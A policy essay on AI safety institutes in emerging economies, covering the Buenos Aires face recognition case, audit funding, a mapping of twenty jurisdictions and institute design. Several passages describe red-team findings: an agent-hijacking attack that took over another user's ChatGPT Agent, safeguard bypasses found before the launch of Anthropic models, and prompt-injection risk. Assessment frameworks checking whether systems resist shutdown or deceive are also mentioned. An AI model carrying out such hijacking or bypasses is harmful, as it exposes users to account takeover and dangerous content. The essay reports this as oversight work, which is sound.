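In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires connected face recognition software to its street cameras to find people on a national list of fugitives. According to a later appeal ruling, *Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, 2023), the plaintiffs cited city figures of 1,648 people handed over to the courts and 141 "false positives", people the police had stopped although no warrant existed. The city blamed mistakes in the fugitive list and in the courts' paperwork, not the software, and said there had been no false positives since September 2019.

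The city had already invited its ombudsman to act as the system's outside auditor, under an agreement that provided for interviews, a visit to the monitoring centre and a review of documents. The ombudsman reported errors in the fugitive list. Nobody in the city government could examine the source code, because the city had bought licences for a service and the developer did not share the code.

ODIA, an Argentine group that works on technology and law, sued in 2020, and the human rights organisation CELS joined the case. The technical examination went much further than the ombudsman's review. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) reports that the city had asked the national identity registry for biometric data almost ten million times, although the fugitive list held no more than 40,000 people. The search system also contained 15,459 people who were not on the list. El Marplatense's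 *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* reports that the city had obtained the data of people including politicians, judges and journalists.

A test of the software's accuracy would have missed the problem. Even if the software had recognised each of the 15,459 people perfectly, the searches would have been unlawful because no judge had ordered them. The experts had to compare the people in the search system with the fugitive list to discover this, and the city might well have refused to give those records to an institute that had no power to demand them.

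Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022 in a ruling that stemmed from the arrest of a woman who should not have been on the list, as La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento* reports. A higher court removed Gallardo from the case that July, but in September the court of first instance declared the system unconstitutional.

In April 2023 the appeals court, the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, upheld that judgment but considered a permanent ban premature. The city may switch the system back on once the oversight bodies are working, someone has tested whether the software affects some groups more than others, and residents have had a chance to learn about it and comment. An AI safety institute could run the test, since the ruling allows for outside help. According to Amnesty International, the system was still off as of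 August 2026.

The judgment stopped only one city's system. Brodersen (2025), in *Reconocimiento facial*, reported that similar systems were advancing in several Argentine provinces. A bill before Argentina's lower house (Cámara de Diputados, 2025) defines independent audits of face recognition but would apply to the provinces only if they chose to join.

### What the institutes' mandates cover

Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate the limits of the institutes' mandates when they say these cover only frontier models and include no monitoring after deployment. The British institute's founding paper also covered bias and harms that appear after release, and Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems. The British government did move closer to their description in February 2025, when it renamed its institute and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes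 such as fraud and child sexual abuse. But that focus still includes a present risk, since anyone with a mobile phone can be a target of fraud.

India's plans fit the description least. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* call for the institute to test AI systems in general, and propose an incident database to collect failures of systems in use. The projects funded so far include work on bias in health care and in farming chatbots.

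The Guidelines do not give the institute a right to examine a system that a state government runs. Amnesty International could not get access to Telangana's Samagra Vedika, which links records about the same person across databases and can affect whether that person gets welfare. Officials might find it harder to turn down a national institute than a foreign campaign group, but they could still refuse.

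The two researchers' account of what the institutes have done so far is better supported. None of the international network's joint tests covered a system that a ministry or hospital was already using.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also support their argument by wrongly attributing the International AI Safety Report to the network of institutes and treating its focus on frontier models as evidence of the network's priorities. Governments launched the series after the 2023 Bletchley summit, before the network existed, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report*. Independent researchers write it, though the British institute provides part of the secretariat. The 2025 edition, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite, also covered bias and privacy. The 2026 edition dropped those subjects to concentrate on frontier risks, so it would have supported their argument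 better.

The people making this argument may also have an interest in promoting audits. Eticas has a commercial arm that sells them, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. Much of the evidence comes from Eticas's own work, including two audits that outsiders cannot read in full. Derechos Digitales independently confirms several central facts, at least for the child-welfare model, such as how the developers chose what to predict and the missing 16- and 17-year-olds.

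### Frontier models reach these countries too

The usual reply to the objection is that advanced models affect people who never chose to use them. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that fewer than 10 percent of people used AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But criminals were already using it for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and groups linked to governments were using it in cyberattacks. A bank in Accra can lose money to such an attack even if none of its customers has ever used a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues also say that there is only limited systematic data on how common and how severe the criminal uses are, so it is hard to say whether these crimes do more harm in Ghana than a bad welfare system would.

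Segun and colleagues, most of them based in Africa, treat both kinds of harm as matters of AI safety. They cite OpenAI's report that it banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential election. They also cite Uganda, where police credited face recognition cameras with helping to trace more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that the government would use the cameras against its opponents. An institute that studied only one of these problems would be of limited use to either country.

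The two kinds of system are also starting to merge, because local services increasingly run on general-purpose models. One of the thirteen projects that Eticas assessed with GIZ gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its developers had checked its answers against prepared questions and had people review sensitive topics, but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a message or document. The international network tested AI agents for that weakness in 2025, so an institute with this experience could have helped the project.

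A small institute in an emerging economy has few testers, and it would add most by having them test local systems and local uses of imported models, provided that richer countries agree to share what they learn about the most advanced models. If the British institute finds that a model can write malware, that finding also applies in Kenya, which gains little by repeating the test. But foreign institutes are unlikely to check whether a Kenyan ministry's welfare system works.

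### Should funders require audits?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think audits are rare because of a lack of money more than a lack of skill, and that auditors will appear once somebody pays them. According to its government, Britain had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024. The two researchers describe their own audits as small, with modest budgets, and as having taken place only because a development bank or agency chose to fund them.

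Their cases only partly support this. In Chile a funder did pay, but the report stayed unpublished. In Buenos Aires the experts needed the court's authority more than a grant. The two researchers call state capacity the hardest constraint they meet, though they mean the capacity to act on a system's warnings, such as getting a landslide alert to a village. A ministry that cannot act on warnings will also struggle to act on an audit.

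Their main proposal is that development banks, aid agencies and foundations make independent evaluation a condition of funding. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year set aside for AI in development, and they know of none that has such a rule. The World Bank's environmental and social framework, which sets conditions for the projects the bank finances, does not mention AI. The Inter-American Development Bank has published a guide, Aránguiz Villagrán's *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (2022), but borrowers do not have to follow it.

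Under the proposal, the depth of an evaluation would depend on how much power the system has over people. The evaluation would continue from design into use, and the project's own budget would pay for it. The contract would also set the terms of publication before anyone knew whether the findings were embarrassing, which would have mattered most for the child-welfare audit.

Trial registration in medicine is an encouraging precedent. In 2005 medical journal editors began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and registrations on the main American website tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57 percent before registration became compulsory to 8 percent afterwards. Other changes in research may explain some of that fall.

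A New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of hiring software had less success. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers it covered published an audit. The proposal has a better chance than a rule that nobody checks, because a funder could hold back the next payment, just as a journal can turn away an unregistered trial.

But funders have their own interests. A development bank wants its projects to look successful, so it may prefer a friendly auditor. Companies that give money can have a similar conflict of interest. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries, partly in credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that the company's own benchmarks will be used to judge whether the resulting services work, and they ask for independent evaluation instead.

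The condition would not cover every system, either. Buenos Aires bought its face recognition licences through a city contract, and a commercial bank usually pays for its own loan model. The two researchers would put the same terms into government purchasing contracts, which could cover a police system if the city were willing to bind itself, but would not cover the bank's model.

Project teams also gain little from a good audit. The thirteen teams that Eticas assessed with GIZ shared their code and data willingly, but fixing every fault would have earned them no certificate, no advantage in public tenders and no better access to funding. A national institute could help by publishing standard tests and keeping a list of competent auditors, so that funders and ministries could recognise good work.

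A grant condition also ends with the grant. A ministry may keep using a model for years after the last payment, while its staff change the data and the people the model scores change. Once the grant has ended, only the country's own law could require another audit.

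## Can an institute without legal powers do the work of regulation?

An institute without legal powers can get a model repaired if the developer is willing. OpenAI reports that it fixed flaws found by the American institute within one business day. A developer has less reason to cooperate when a repair is expensive or mainly helps people in a small market, and then someone needs the power to require it. Even without an AI law, government buyers, central banks and some ministries can already put pressure on companies, though mostly on those that sell or use AI in the country.

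### The case for an institute instead of a law

Parliaments struggle to write good rules for a technology that few people in government understand. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) lists a shortage of skilled staff, worsened by emigration, among the main obstacles to regulation in poorer countries. An institute gives skilled staff a place to work. After two years of testing health and farming chatbots, they could tell legislators which faults are common and which tests detect them.

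Laws written without this knowledge tend to be vague. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, official texts call for sixteen kinds of test or check. Most do not specify which benchmark to use or what counts as a pass, so a company could meet the requirement with almost any test.

Early rules can also go out of date. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* describes the EU's AI Act as a snapshot of "2023's best and worst assumptions about AI". A computing threshold, for instance, will miss more models as developers learn to train capable ones with less computing power. An institute can rewrite a test in weeks, while amending a law may take years.

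This is a better argument against putting technical details in a statute than against having a statute at all. A power to demand a company's test records would be as useful for the models of 2030 as for today's. South Korea put its computing threshold in a decree, which the government can change without a new act.

Compliance costs are another reason for caution. A large foreign developer can spread its legal costs over worldwide sales, but a startup in Nairobi or Pune cannot. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of TalentiFi-X, argues that a blanket AI law would burden Indian startups that build on foreign models. Kenya's Senate committee had a similar worry about the country's AI bill.

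But Mangalwedhe would make rules binding for the use of AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains a model at frontier scale or a system in use causes widespread harm.

The Tony Blair Institute also argues that waiting to legislate can discourage investment, because businesses need some certainty about the rules before they invest.

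### Should these countries govern deployment only?

The remaining argument is that a country with no frontier AI developer of its own has little leverage over foreign ones. Leicht argues this about "middle powers", by which he mostly means rich countries other than the United States and China.

Advocates of AI safety have often hoped that such countries could influence American developers by setting conditions for entering their markets. Leicht points out that if a market is too valuable to leave, strict conditions force a developer to change how it builds its models, so the country is in effect regulating development in the United States. Once a condition becomes annoying enough, the developer can ask the US administration for help, and the country risks retaliation.

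In Leicht's account, the EU's data protection law avoided much of this trouble because officials worked it out before most politicians and voters were paying attention. AI now gets too much attention for that to work again. A government that tries anyway uses up bargaining power it could have spent on its own needs.

Leicht thinks these countries should concentrate on what happens when AI arrives. They could build defences against AI-enabled crime, prepare for lost jobs and tax revenue, and plan how to use the technology well. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) likewise think that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

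This argument has two gaps when applied to emerging economies. The first is money. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht treats low- and middle-income countries as a separate case, with fewer options and usually no strategically vital assets. They probably have even less influence over developers than Germany does, but they also have less money to spend on defences. Some could offer sites and electricity for American data centres, which Leicht suggests as a way to secure access to frontier models. A government making such a deal could also ask for test access for its institute.

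The other gap is that deployers cannot fix every problem in a model. For example, Schwab and colleagues note that a model's ability to generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A platform can block such images, but it cannot remove the ability from a model it rents.

Leicht may also be too pessimistic about Europe. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is an effective tool, and he wrote in January 2026, seven months before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Even if he is right, his argument supports aiming the law at deployers, whom a small country can reach, rather than replacing the law with an institute.

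### What twenty jurisdictions have put in writing

Schwab and colleagues' mapping from August 2026 allows a comparison of these arguments with what governments have done in nineteen countries and territories and the European Union. The researchers chose these places partly for regional spread and for the languages the team could read, so the sample is not random. To check that the sample covered a wide range, they scored each place except the EU on measures such as economic weight, computing resources and diplomacy. Kenya scored lowest, at 3.42 out of 10, and France highest, at 8.15.

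Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept documents that defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or that contained provisions aimed at the particular risks of such models. This left 101 documents, including laws, guidance, strategies and bills.

The researchers then searched each document section by section for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluation, prohibitions and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, how firm the wording was and whether the document was legally binding. They recorded wording and legal force separately because guidance may use the word "must" without being legally binding. They found 382 provisions and recorded 205 absences, which were cases where a full search found no provision.

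Claude Opus helped extract about 80 percent of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction, but the team held interviews only for Canada, Chile and Japan.

The mapping shows what texts require, but usually cannot show whether anyone obeys them. It also leaves out defence, court rulings and general laws that do not address general-purpose AI. It would therefore exclude Brazil's order against Meta over training data, which rested on ordinary data protection law. Counting provisions can mislead, since a long guide with many sections produces more of them than a short, strict law. Because the researchers built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, the EU was likely to look thorough.

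Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions on evaluation, but only six of the 136 provisions are binding. Two of those six set up institutions without requiring any evaluation. The other four are the EU's duty on developers of the riskiest models, an assessment that the EU's AI Office carries out itself, an article of South Korea's AI act, and Brazil's rule on auditing AI in the courts.

Binding duties on developers to evaluate their models are extremely rare, though the study is inconsistent about whether South Korea has one. Its summary reports none outside the EU, but its detailed results count the Korean article as one.

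Most of the evaluation provisions, 90 of 136, allow or require self-assessment. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some offer a choice between the two. Self-assessment is useful because developers know their own models best. But when a text does not set a pass mark, a company that tests itself can choose an easy test and announce that it passed.

Governments have been quicker to set up testing bodies than to require tests. Twenty-three of the provisions create institutes, toolkits or similar arrangements without requiring anyone to carry out an evaluation. Supporters of an institute recommend this order, with expertise first and rules later, but data from a single point in time cannot show whether the rules follow. The expert the researchers interviewed about Canada, which is expanding its institute, did not expect a general AI law there. Britain has had an institute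 for three years and still has no such law.

Only one of the eleven evaluation bodies, the EU's, can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues argue that the others can't because governments set them up to measure and advise. Better tests and reports would not change that. A government would have to change the body's mandate or give someone else a duty to respond to its findings.

Enforcement powers in these countries belong mostly to older institutions. Nearly half of the 144 public bodies in the mapping have them, but only four of the 31 created specifically for AI do: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. When a text assigns an independent body to monitor breaches of a ban, that body is a court, a police force, a ministry or another existing institution, never an AI institute. The researchers hypothesize that governments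 have relied on institutions that already had a relationship with the companies concerned.

### Rules without an institute

Seven countries in the sample are usually counted as emerging economies: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa, although the World Bank classes Chile as high-income. Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have no binding provision on general-purpose AI in any of the four areas.

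The richer members are only slightly more likely to have binding provisions. Six of the thirteen have none of their own: France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Switzerland and, apart from a free zone in Dubai, the United Arab Emirates. EU law does bind France and Germany. The gap in testing bodies is much wider. Ten of the thirteen have one, but among the seven only India does.

India's nine documents contain twenty provisions and cover all four areas, but only one document, the 2026 rules for online platforms, is binding. India's evaluation provisions are mostly published methods and recommendations that companies can ignore.

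Brazil, by contrast, has no evaluation body but has 18 of the sample's 85 binding provisions, second only to the EU's 26. A resolution from its judicial council is the only single-sector document that covers all four areas. It requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the council can order corrective action if they do not.

This counts against the idea that a country must build a national testing body before it writes rules. The judicial council needed to know what judges do and what could go wrong if software did part of it, not how to test a frontier model for cyberattack skills. The mapping cannot show how well the resolution works, and the courts may yet find they need better testers. But existing regulators often know the field in which AI is used, and for many uses that knowledge matters at least as much as knowledge of the model.

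### How to compel companies without an AI law

The easiest way for a government to impose a test is to refuse to buy anything that has not passed it. Japan's June 2026 guideline on buying generative AI calls for tests and conformity checks through procurement check sheets. Officials verify a system before release and again after a major update to the model. Companies are not legally required to go through this process, but they lose the sale if they refuse.

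The Australian state of New South Wales applies a similar idea to its own agencies. A government circular requires them to use an assessment framework that covers, among other things, whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception.

An institute could write such a check sheet for an emerging economy's ministries, and India's planned list of approved bidders for government AI projects would be an obvious place to use one. A foreign developer might not complete the paperwork for a small contract, but the local company reselling its model would have a reason to. The method works only if officials are willing to reject a cheap or politically favoured product, and it does not cover private sales.

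Purchasing rules can also turn into protectionism. Leicht distinguishes conditions that require evidence from every supplier from those that favour domestic suppliers, which he thinks leave a country with worse technology. Schwab and colleagues found no conditions favouring domestic suppliers, while Leicht reports that much of Europe and East Asia already favours domestic models in government purchasing. Both may be right, because Schwab and colleagues were mapping safety provisions, not industrial policy.

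Regulators can use licences to press private companies to follow guidance. In February 2026 the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued non-binding guidance that asks banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. According to an expert who reviewed the mapping's findings, a bank that ignores the guidance risks its licence, so in practice it works like law.

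The mapping includes five such documents for finance, from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India. A body with enforcement powers backs at least some of the recommendations in each except India's, which is a committee's report to the Reserve Bank rather than an instruction from it. The committee proposed adversarial testing and independent audits of AI in finance, which the Reserve Bank could require of banks without waiting for Parliament.

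A licence gives a regulator power only over the companies it licenses, and usually only over the problems it already deals with. A bank may have to report fraud or a service failure, but if its chatbot gives customers poor advice without causing either, the bank may have no duty to tell anyone.

In some countries, a ministry can get companies to comply through guidance alone. The expert interviewed about Japan said that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert's example was guidance on screening telecoms suppliers for national security, which named no company, although everyone knew which one it meant. This is one person's account, but an expert on Chile described something similar. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. The companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves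 as AI.

In 2024 India's technology ministry issued an advisory that required companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools. The ministry withdrew the requirement after industry objected, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Companies treat guidance as an order only when they expect the government to stand by it, and these companies evidently thought they could change the ministry's mind.

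Governments have good reasons not to rely on this kind of pressure even where it works. No parliament has debated the rule, and a company may have no formal decision to challenge in court. The expert on Chile thought that sector authorities keep up with technology better than legislators do, but accepted that the method is less democratic. A ministry that can get companies to act on hints about safety can also use hints to suppress criticism.

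None of these methods gives a government much control over the model itself. Of the 97 single-sector provisions in the mapping, four deal with evaluating the developer's model, and none of these is enforceable.

### Have institutes' tests changed any models?

The clearest documented case is from 2025, when the American institute tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. Its researchers found conventional software weaknesses. According to CyberScoop, engineers first thought these were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other safeguards. The researchers then combined them with agent hijacking, which corrupts the information an agent uses to decide what to do. The combined attack let them take over another user's agent about half the time and pose as that user on websites where the user had logged in.

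The institute reported the flaws to OpenAI, which says it fixed them within one business day. No law required OpenAI to allow the tests or fix the flaws. Between May and August of the same year, the British institute also worked with the company to test and improve the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It has helped other developers fix dozens of weaknesses too. Together, these cases are good evidence that voluntary testing can make products safer.

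It is weaker evidence that testing can replace regulation. OpenAI had strong reasons to fix the flaw, which put its own customers at risk and was evidently quick to fix. OpenAI also benefits from publicizing the episode. Neither account describes a developer postponing a release because of an institute's findings. That would be a harder test of voluntary influence, because the developer would lose sales and a competitor may get ahead.

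In its dispute with Brazil's data protection authority, Meta stood to lose training data that it wanted. It made concessions only after the authority issued an order backed by a daily fine. Non-binding advice from an institute would probably have achieved less.

Whether a developer will cooperate voluntarily with an emerging economy's institute depends on the kind of fault the institute finds. If an institute in Nairobi showed that an attacker could take over anyone's AI agent, the developer would probably fix the problem quickly, as software companies often do when outside researchers report serious flaws. The institute would need only skilled staff and an ordinary user account.

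A developer has less reason to fix a fault that affects only local users. To stop a model from misreading a local expression for broken waters, it might have to collect new examples, retrain the model and check that nothing else had become worse, all for a small number of customers. It could acknowledge the institute's report but give the problem low priority. The institute would do better to warn the clinics, or to persuade the health ministry to stop paying for the service until the fault is fixed.

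Several institutes might have more influence together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the international network as a loose one for sharing information about AI risks. The network is not designed for political action, though Chatham House thinks governments could use it to coordinate. A developer would find it harder to ignore a fault that members found in ten languages than one that Kenya found only in Kiswahili.

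Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the Indian company AiEnsured wants an independent regulator to deal with developers that still refuse. It could demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay releases. Padmanabhuni specialises in AI testing and might gain business if tests were required, but an institute that can only advise has no substitute for these powers. Even a regulator with them could delay a foreign model only in India. The developer could release it everywhere else, and criminals abroad could still use it against Indians.

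## Should the institute sit beside the regulator or inside it?

Developers are likely to share more information with an AI safety institute that is separate from the regulator, and its testers can serve several regulators at once. An institute inside a regulator can act on its own findings without persuading another office. For an emerging economy, the choice depends largely on whether its existing regulators could act on the findings of a separate institute.

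Much of the recent argument comes from Britain, where the institute has no legal powers and no regulator has to respond to it. The main example of combining the two roles is the EU's AI Office, which can test general-purpose models and enforce the AI Act's rules on them.

### Will developers still talk to the testers?

Developers know things about an unreleased model that outsiders may not discover in a few weeks of testing, such as which safeguards failed in the company's own trials. Supporters of a separate institute expect engineers to be more open with a tester who cannot fine their employer.

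The British record partly supports keeping the institute separate from the regulator. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, credits the British institute's good relations with developers for pre-release access that no other independent body has achieved. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, recommends making the British institute an independent arm's-length body but not a regulator. Participants at an Indian roundtable wanted the same for their own planned institute, as Ikigai Law reported in *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025).

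But goodwill can run out, as it did for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents. A legal power would secure access and documents, but perhaps not candour, because a company that receives a formal demand will pass it to its lawyers, who will answer the question and volunteer little else.

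The EU should soon provide better evidence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed its code of practice while the AI Office could still only deal with them informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so the prospect of enforcement did not stop them from cooperating. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to compel cooperation, and draft rules would let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure (MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*). It is too early to tell whether the companies' engineers will now tell the Office less.

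Developers might also delay or withhold their models in a country whose testers have legal powers. An opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), cites a finding that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. The figures come from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. But GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any of the delays. Britain had no AI regulator in that period, so a regulator cannot have caused the delays there.

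The study attributes the difference between Britain and the EU mainly to data protection. Their laws are similar, but EU authorities enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how those laws applied to language models. The data end before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so they can't settle the argument. But they do suggest that an emerging economy should publish clear rules before it demands access, since a developer has less to lose by skipping a small market.

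### Who acts on a bad result?

A member of the House of Lords told the government that the British institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that some of these methods could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic launched the models anyway. A minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

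This exchange does not show how serious the flaws were or whether Anthropic had fixed some of them. Skilled testers can eventually get around most models' safeguards, so releasing a model with known flaws may be reasonable. But Anthropic alone made that decision because, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the institute can only advise. The campaign group ControlAI would solve this by turning the institutes into independent national regulators.

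The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when a model causes harm (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). Such a regulator could absorb the safety institute or work alongside it.

One reason to keep the institute outside the regulator is that testers make mistakes, as Singapore's did in the first joint testing exercise. The regulator's officials have less reason to defend a faulty result if the testers are not their colleagues, but they still need to understand the test well enough to question it.

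But if the institute and the regulator are separate, a finding can also go unaddressed because neither office takes responsibility for it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that Britain has many regulators dealing with some AI harms but no single body coordinating them, which leaves some people without redress. The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator.

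The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April that the government has preferred to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" and have the institute supply evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This approach suits a faulty loan model, which a banking regulator can deal with, but it does little about a model that helps criminals break into banks, because the criminals won't submit to a regulator's oversight.

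### Independence from ministers and companies

A separate institute needs developers' permission to do its most valuable work, so it has a reason not to embarrass them. If it belongs to a technology ministry, it may also be reluctant to criticise projects the minister favours. A regulator with a fixed budget and a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss is better protected from these pressures. But companies lobby regulators too, and testers inside a regulator can still face political pressure. The EU's AI Office, for example, is part of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry.

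The advantage of separating the institute from the regulator is that each can contradict the other in public. For this to work, they need different ministers, or at least different budgets. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, argues that evaluators should be independent of suppliers, the police and any part of government that has staked its reputation on the technology. It also recommends that evaluators publish their methods and findings in enough detail for outsiders to check.

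Independence from the government matters especially where the government is the main user of AI. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because Telangana's Samagra Vedika system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Pattanaik wants an Indian AI law to hold the state to the same standard as business. A testing unit inside the ministry that bought such a system would be badly placed to expose the fault, whatever its legal powers.

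Parliament can also supervise testers, provided they appear before it. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request for a meeting with the British institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. A statute could require the institute's director to give evidence every year.

The US administration has reportedly considered a different kind of independence. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm citing Bloomberg, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an agency to vet AI models that would resemble FINRA and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA supervises American stockbrokers and is funded largely by fees and fines from them. A similar agency for AI could pay good salaries without depending on a ministry's budget, but it might become too friendly with the companies that fund it. A country without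 large developers would also struggle to copy this arrangement, because it would have few companies to charge.

### Using scarce experts

Suppose a country can hire fifteen people who know how to evaluate a modern AI model. Splitting them equally among five sector regulators would leave each with three, too few to run a large test. An institute avoids this by keeping the testers together, whether it sits beside the regulator or inside it.

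The study of policing makes the same point about police forces, which cannot each build a capable team because the skill is among the scarcest in the field. It therefore recommends one central body, with regulatory authority so that the experts' findings count. The main objection is that enforcement takes up experts' time. A company that contests an order will dispute the test behind it, and the testers must then prepare evidence and answer the company's own experts. If five of the fifteen spend half the year on such cases, the country loses a sixth of its testing capacity.

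Separate institutes also create work that is easy to overlook. Their staff must explain each result to the banking, health and telecoms regulators, and each regulator needs at least one person who can read a test report critically.

A separate institute may find it easier to recruit researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Researchers may be less keen to join a body that spends much of its time on licences and appeals, though a regulator could reduce this problem by giving them their own research unit.

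A hub-and-spoke structure also works better outside a regulator. Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, recommends including universities, startups, large companies and civil society groups as spokes, which would let a small central office draw on many more people. But a regulator could hardly let a company examine a competitor's confidential records or help decide on a fine.

### Surviving a change of government

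British ministers created their institute, and have since changed its work, without legislation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies two shifts in the institute's mandate within 15 months. After a critical report by MPs in 2024, the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*), but it has not done so.

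An institute whose influence comes from its place in government can lose that influence in a single reshuffle. In July 2026, in his first week as UK prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the department responsible for science and technology. The UK's institute moved to a new unit at the centre of government (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*), and probably gained influence from being closer to the prime minister. The same reorganisation sent the Government Digital Service to the culture department, which Ball describes as having little political clout.

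Laws are harder to undo because parliament has to repeal them, while a ministry can withdraw its own rules much faster. Pattanaik notes that India's 2024 approval requirement for new AI tools lasted about two weeks.

But a hostile government can still weaken a statutory body by cutting its budget, leaving the director's post empty or appointing a director who never opens a case. A badly written statute is also hard to correct, whereas a minister can quickly change an informal institute's task if the technology changes.

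Whichever design a government chooses, it can protect part of the work by publishing it. A university could keep using a published Hindi test set, or software such as Britain's Inspect, after the institute closed. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that tools give only partial protection if nobody has the authority to act on the results.

### An institute with its own statute

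A middle design would give the institute some legal powers and leave punishment to the regulator. A statute would set up the institute, protect its director and budget, and let it demand access to models and records. If a company refused, the institute could ask a court to enforce the demand. The institute would have to send serious findings to a named regulator, which would have to reply in writing by a deadline, either ordering a remedy or explaining why not.

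America's National Transportation Safety Board works much this way. It investigates accidents and can subpoena records, but it cannot change safety rules or fine an airline. The secretary of transportation has 90 days to reply to a recommendation from the board and must give reasons for refusing it. Courts cannot use the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so people have less to fear from admitting mistakes to investigators.

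The British committee's list of ten gaps in AI safety law includes the missing power to obtain models and, as a separate problem, the missing power to stop their deployment. Under the middle design, Parliament could give the first power to the institute and the second to a regulator.

Developers may object that an institute with a duty to report them is effectively a regulator. The statute could partly address this concern by protecting trade secrets and, except in an emergency, giving developers time to fix a fault before the institute reports it. Developers would probably still be less frank with the institute.

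Supporters of a single body have the opposite complaint, that a regulator could refuse every recommendation. It could, but only in public, and legislators, journalists and courts could then question its reasons. That scrutiny would more often embarrass a capable regulator into acting than help an office with no competent staff.

The demand for access is also harder to enforce against a company abroad. An emerging economy could place the duty on local deployers instead. A bank, for example, would have to ensure that its contract with the developer allowed the institute to test the system. A developer that refused this clause would lose the bank as a customer.

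### How a test result becomes a duty

A finding can become binding by several routes, and both designs can use all of them.

The institute can write its test into a technical standard, which must include a pass mark, and a law or regulation can then cite that standard. Citing a particular edition means somebody has to amend the law or regulation whenever the test changes. Citing "the latest edition" avoids this, but lets the standards committee change companies' duties without a vote in parliament.

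A government department can make the test a condition of purchase. The supplier's duty then comes from the contract, and the department can withhold payment if the product fails. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) suggests that buyers of AI agents ask what the agent has permission to do, how the supplier restricts the agent's outside connections and which actions need human approval. This is probably the quickest route, because an official can put these questions into the next tender.

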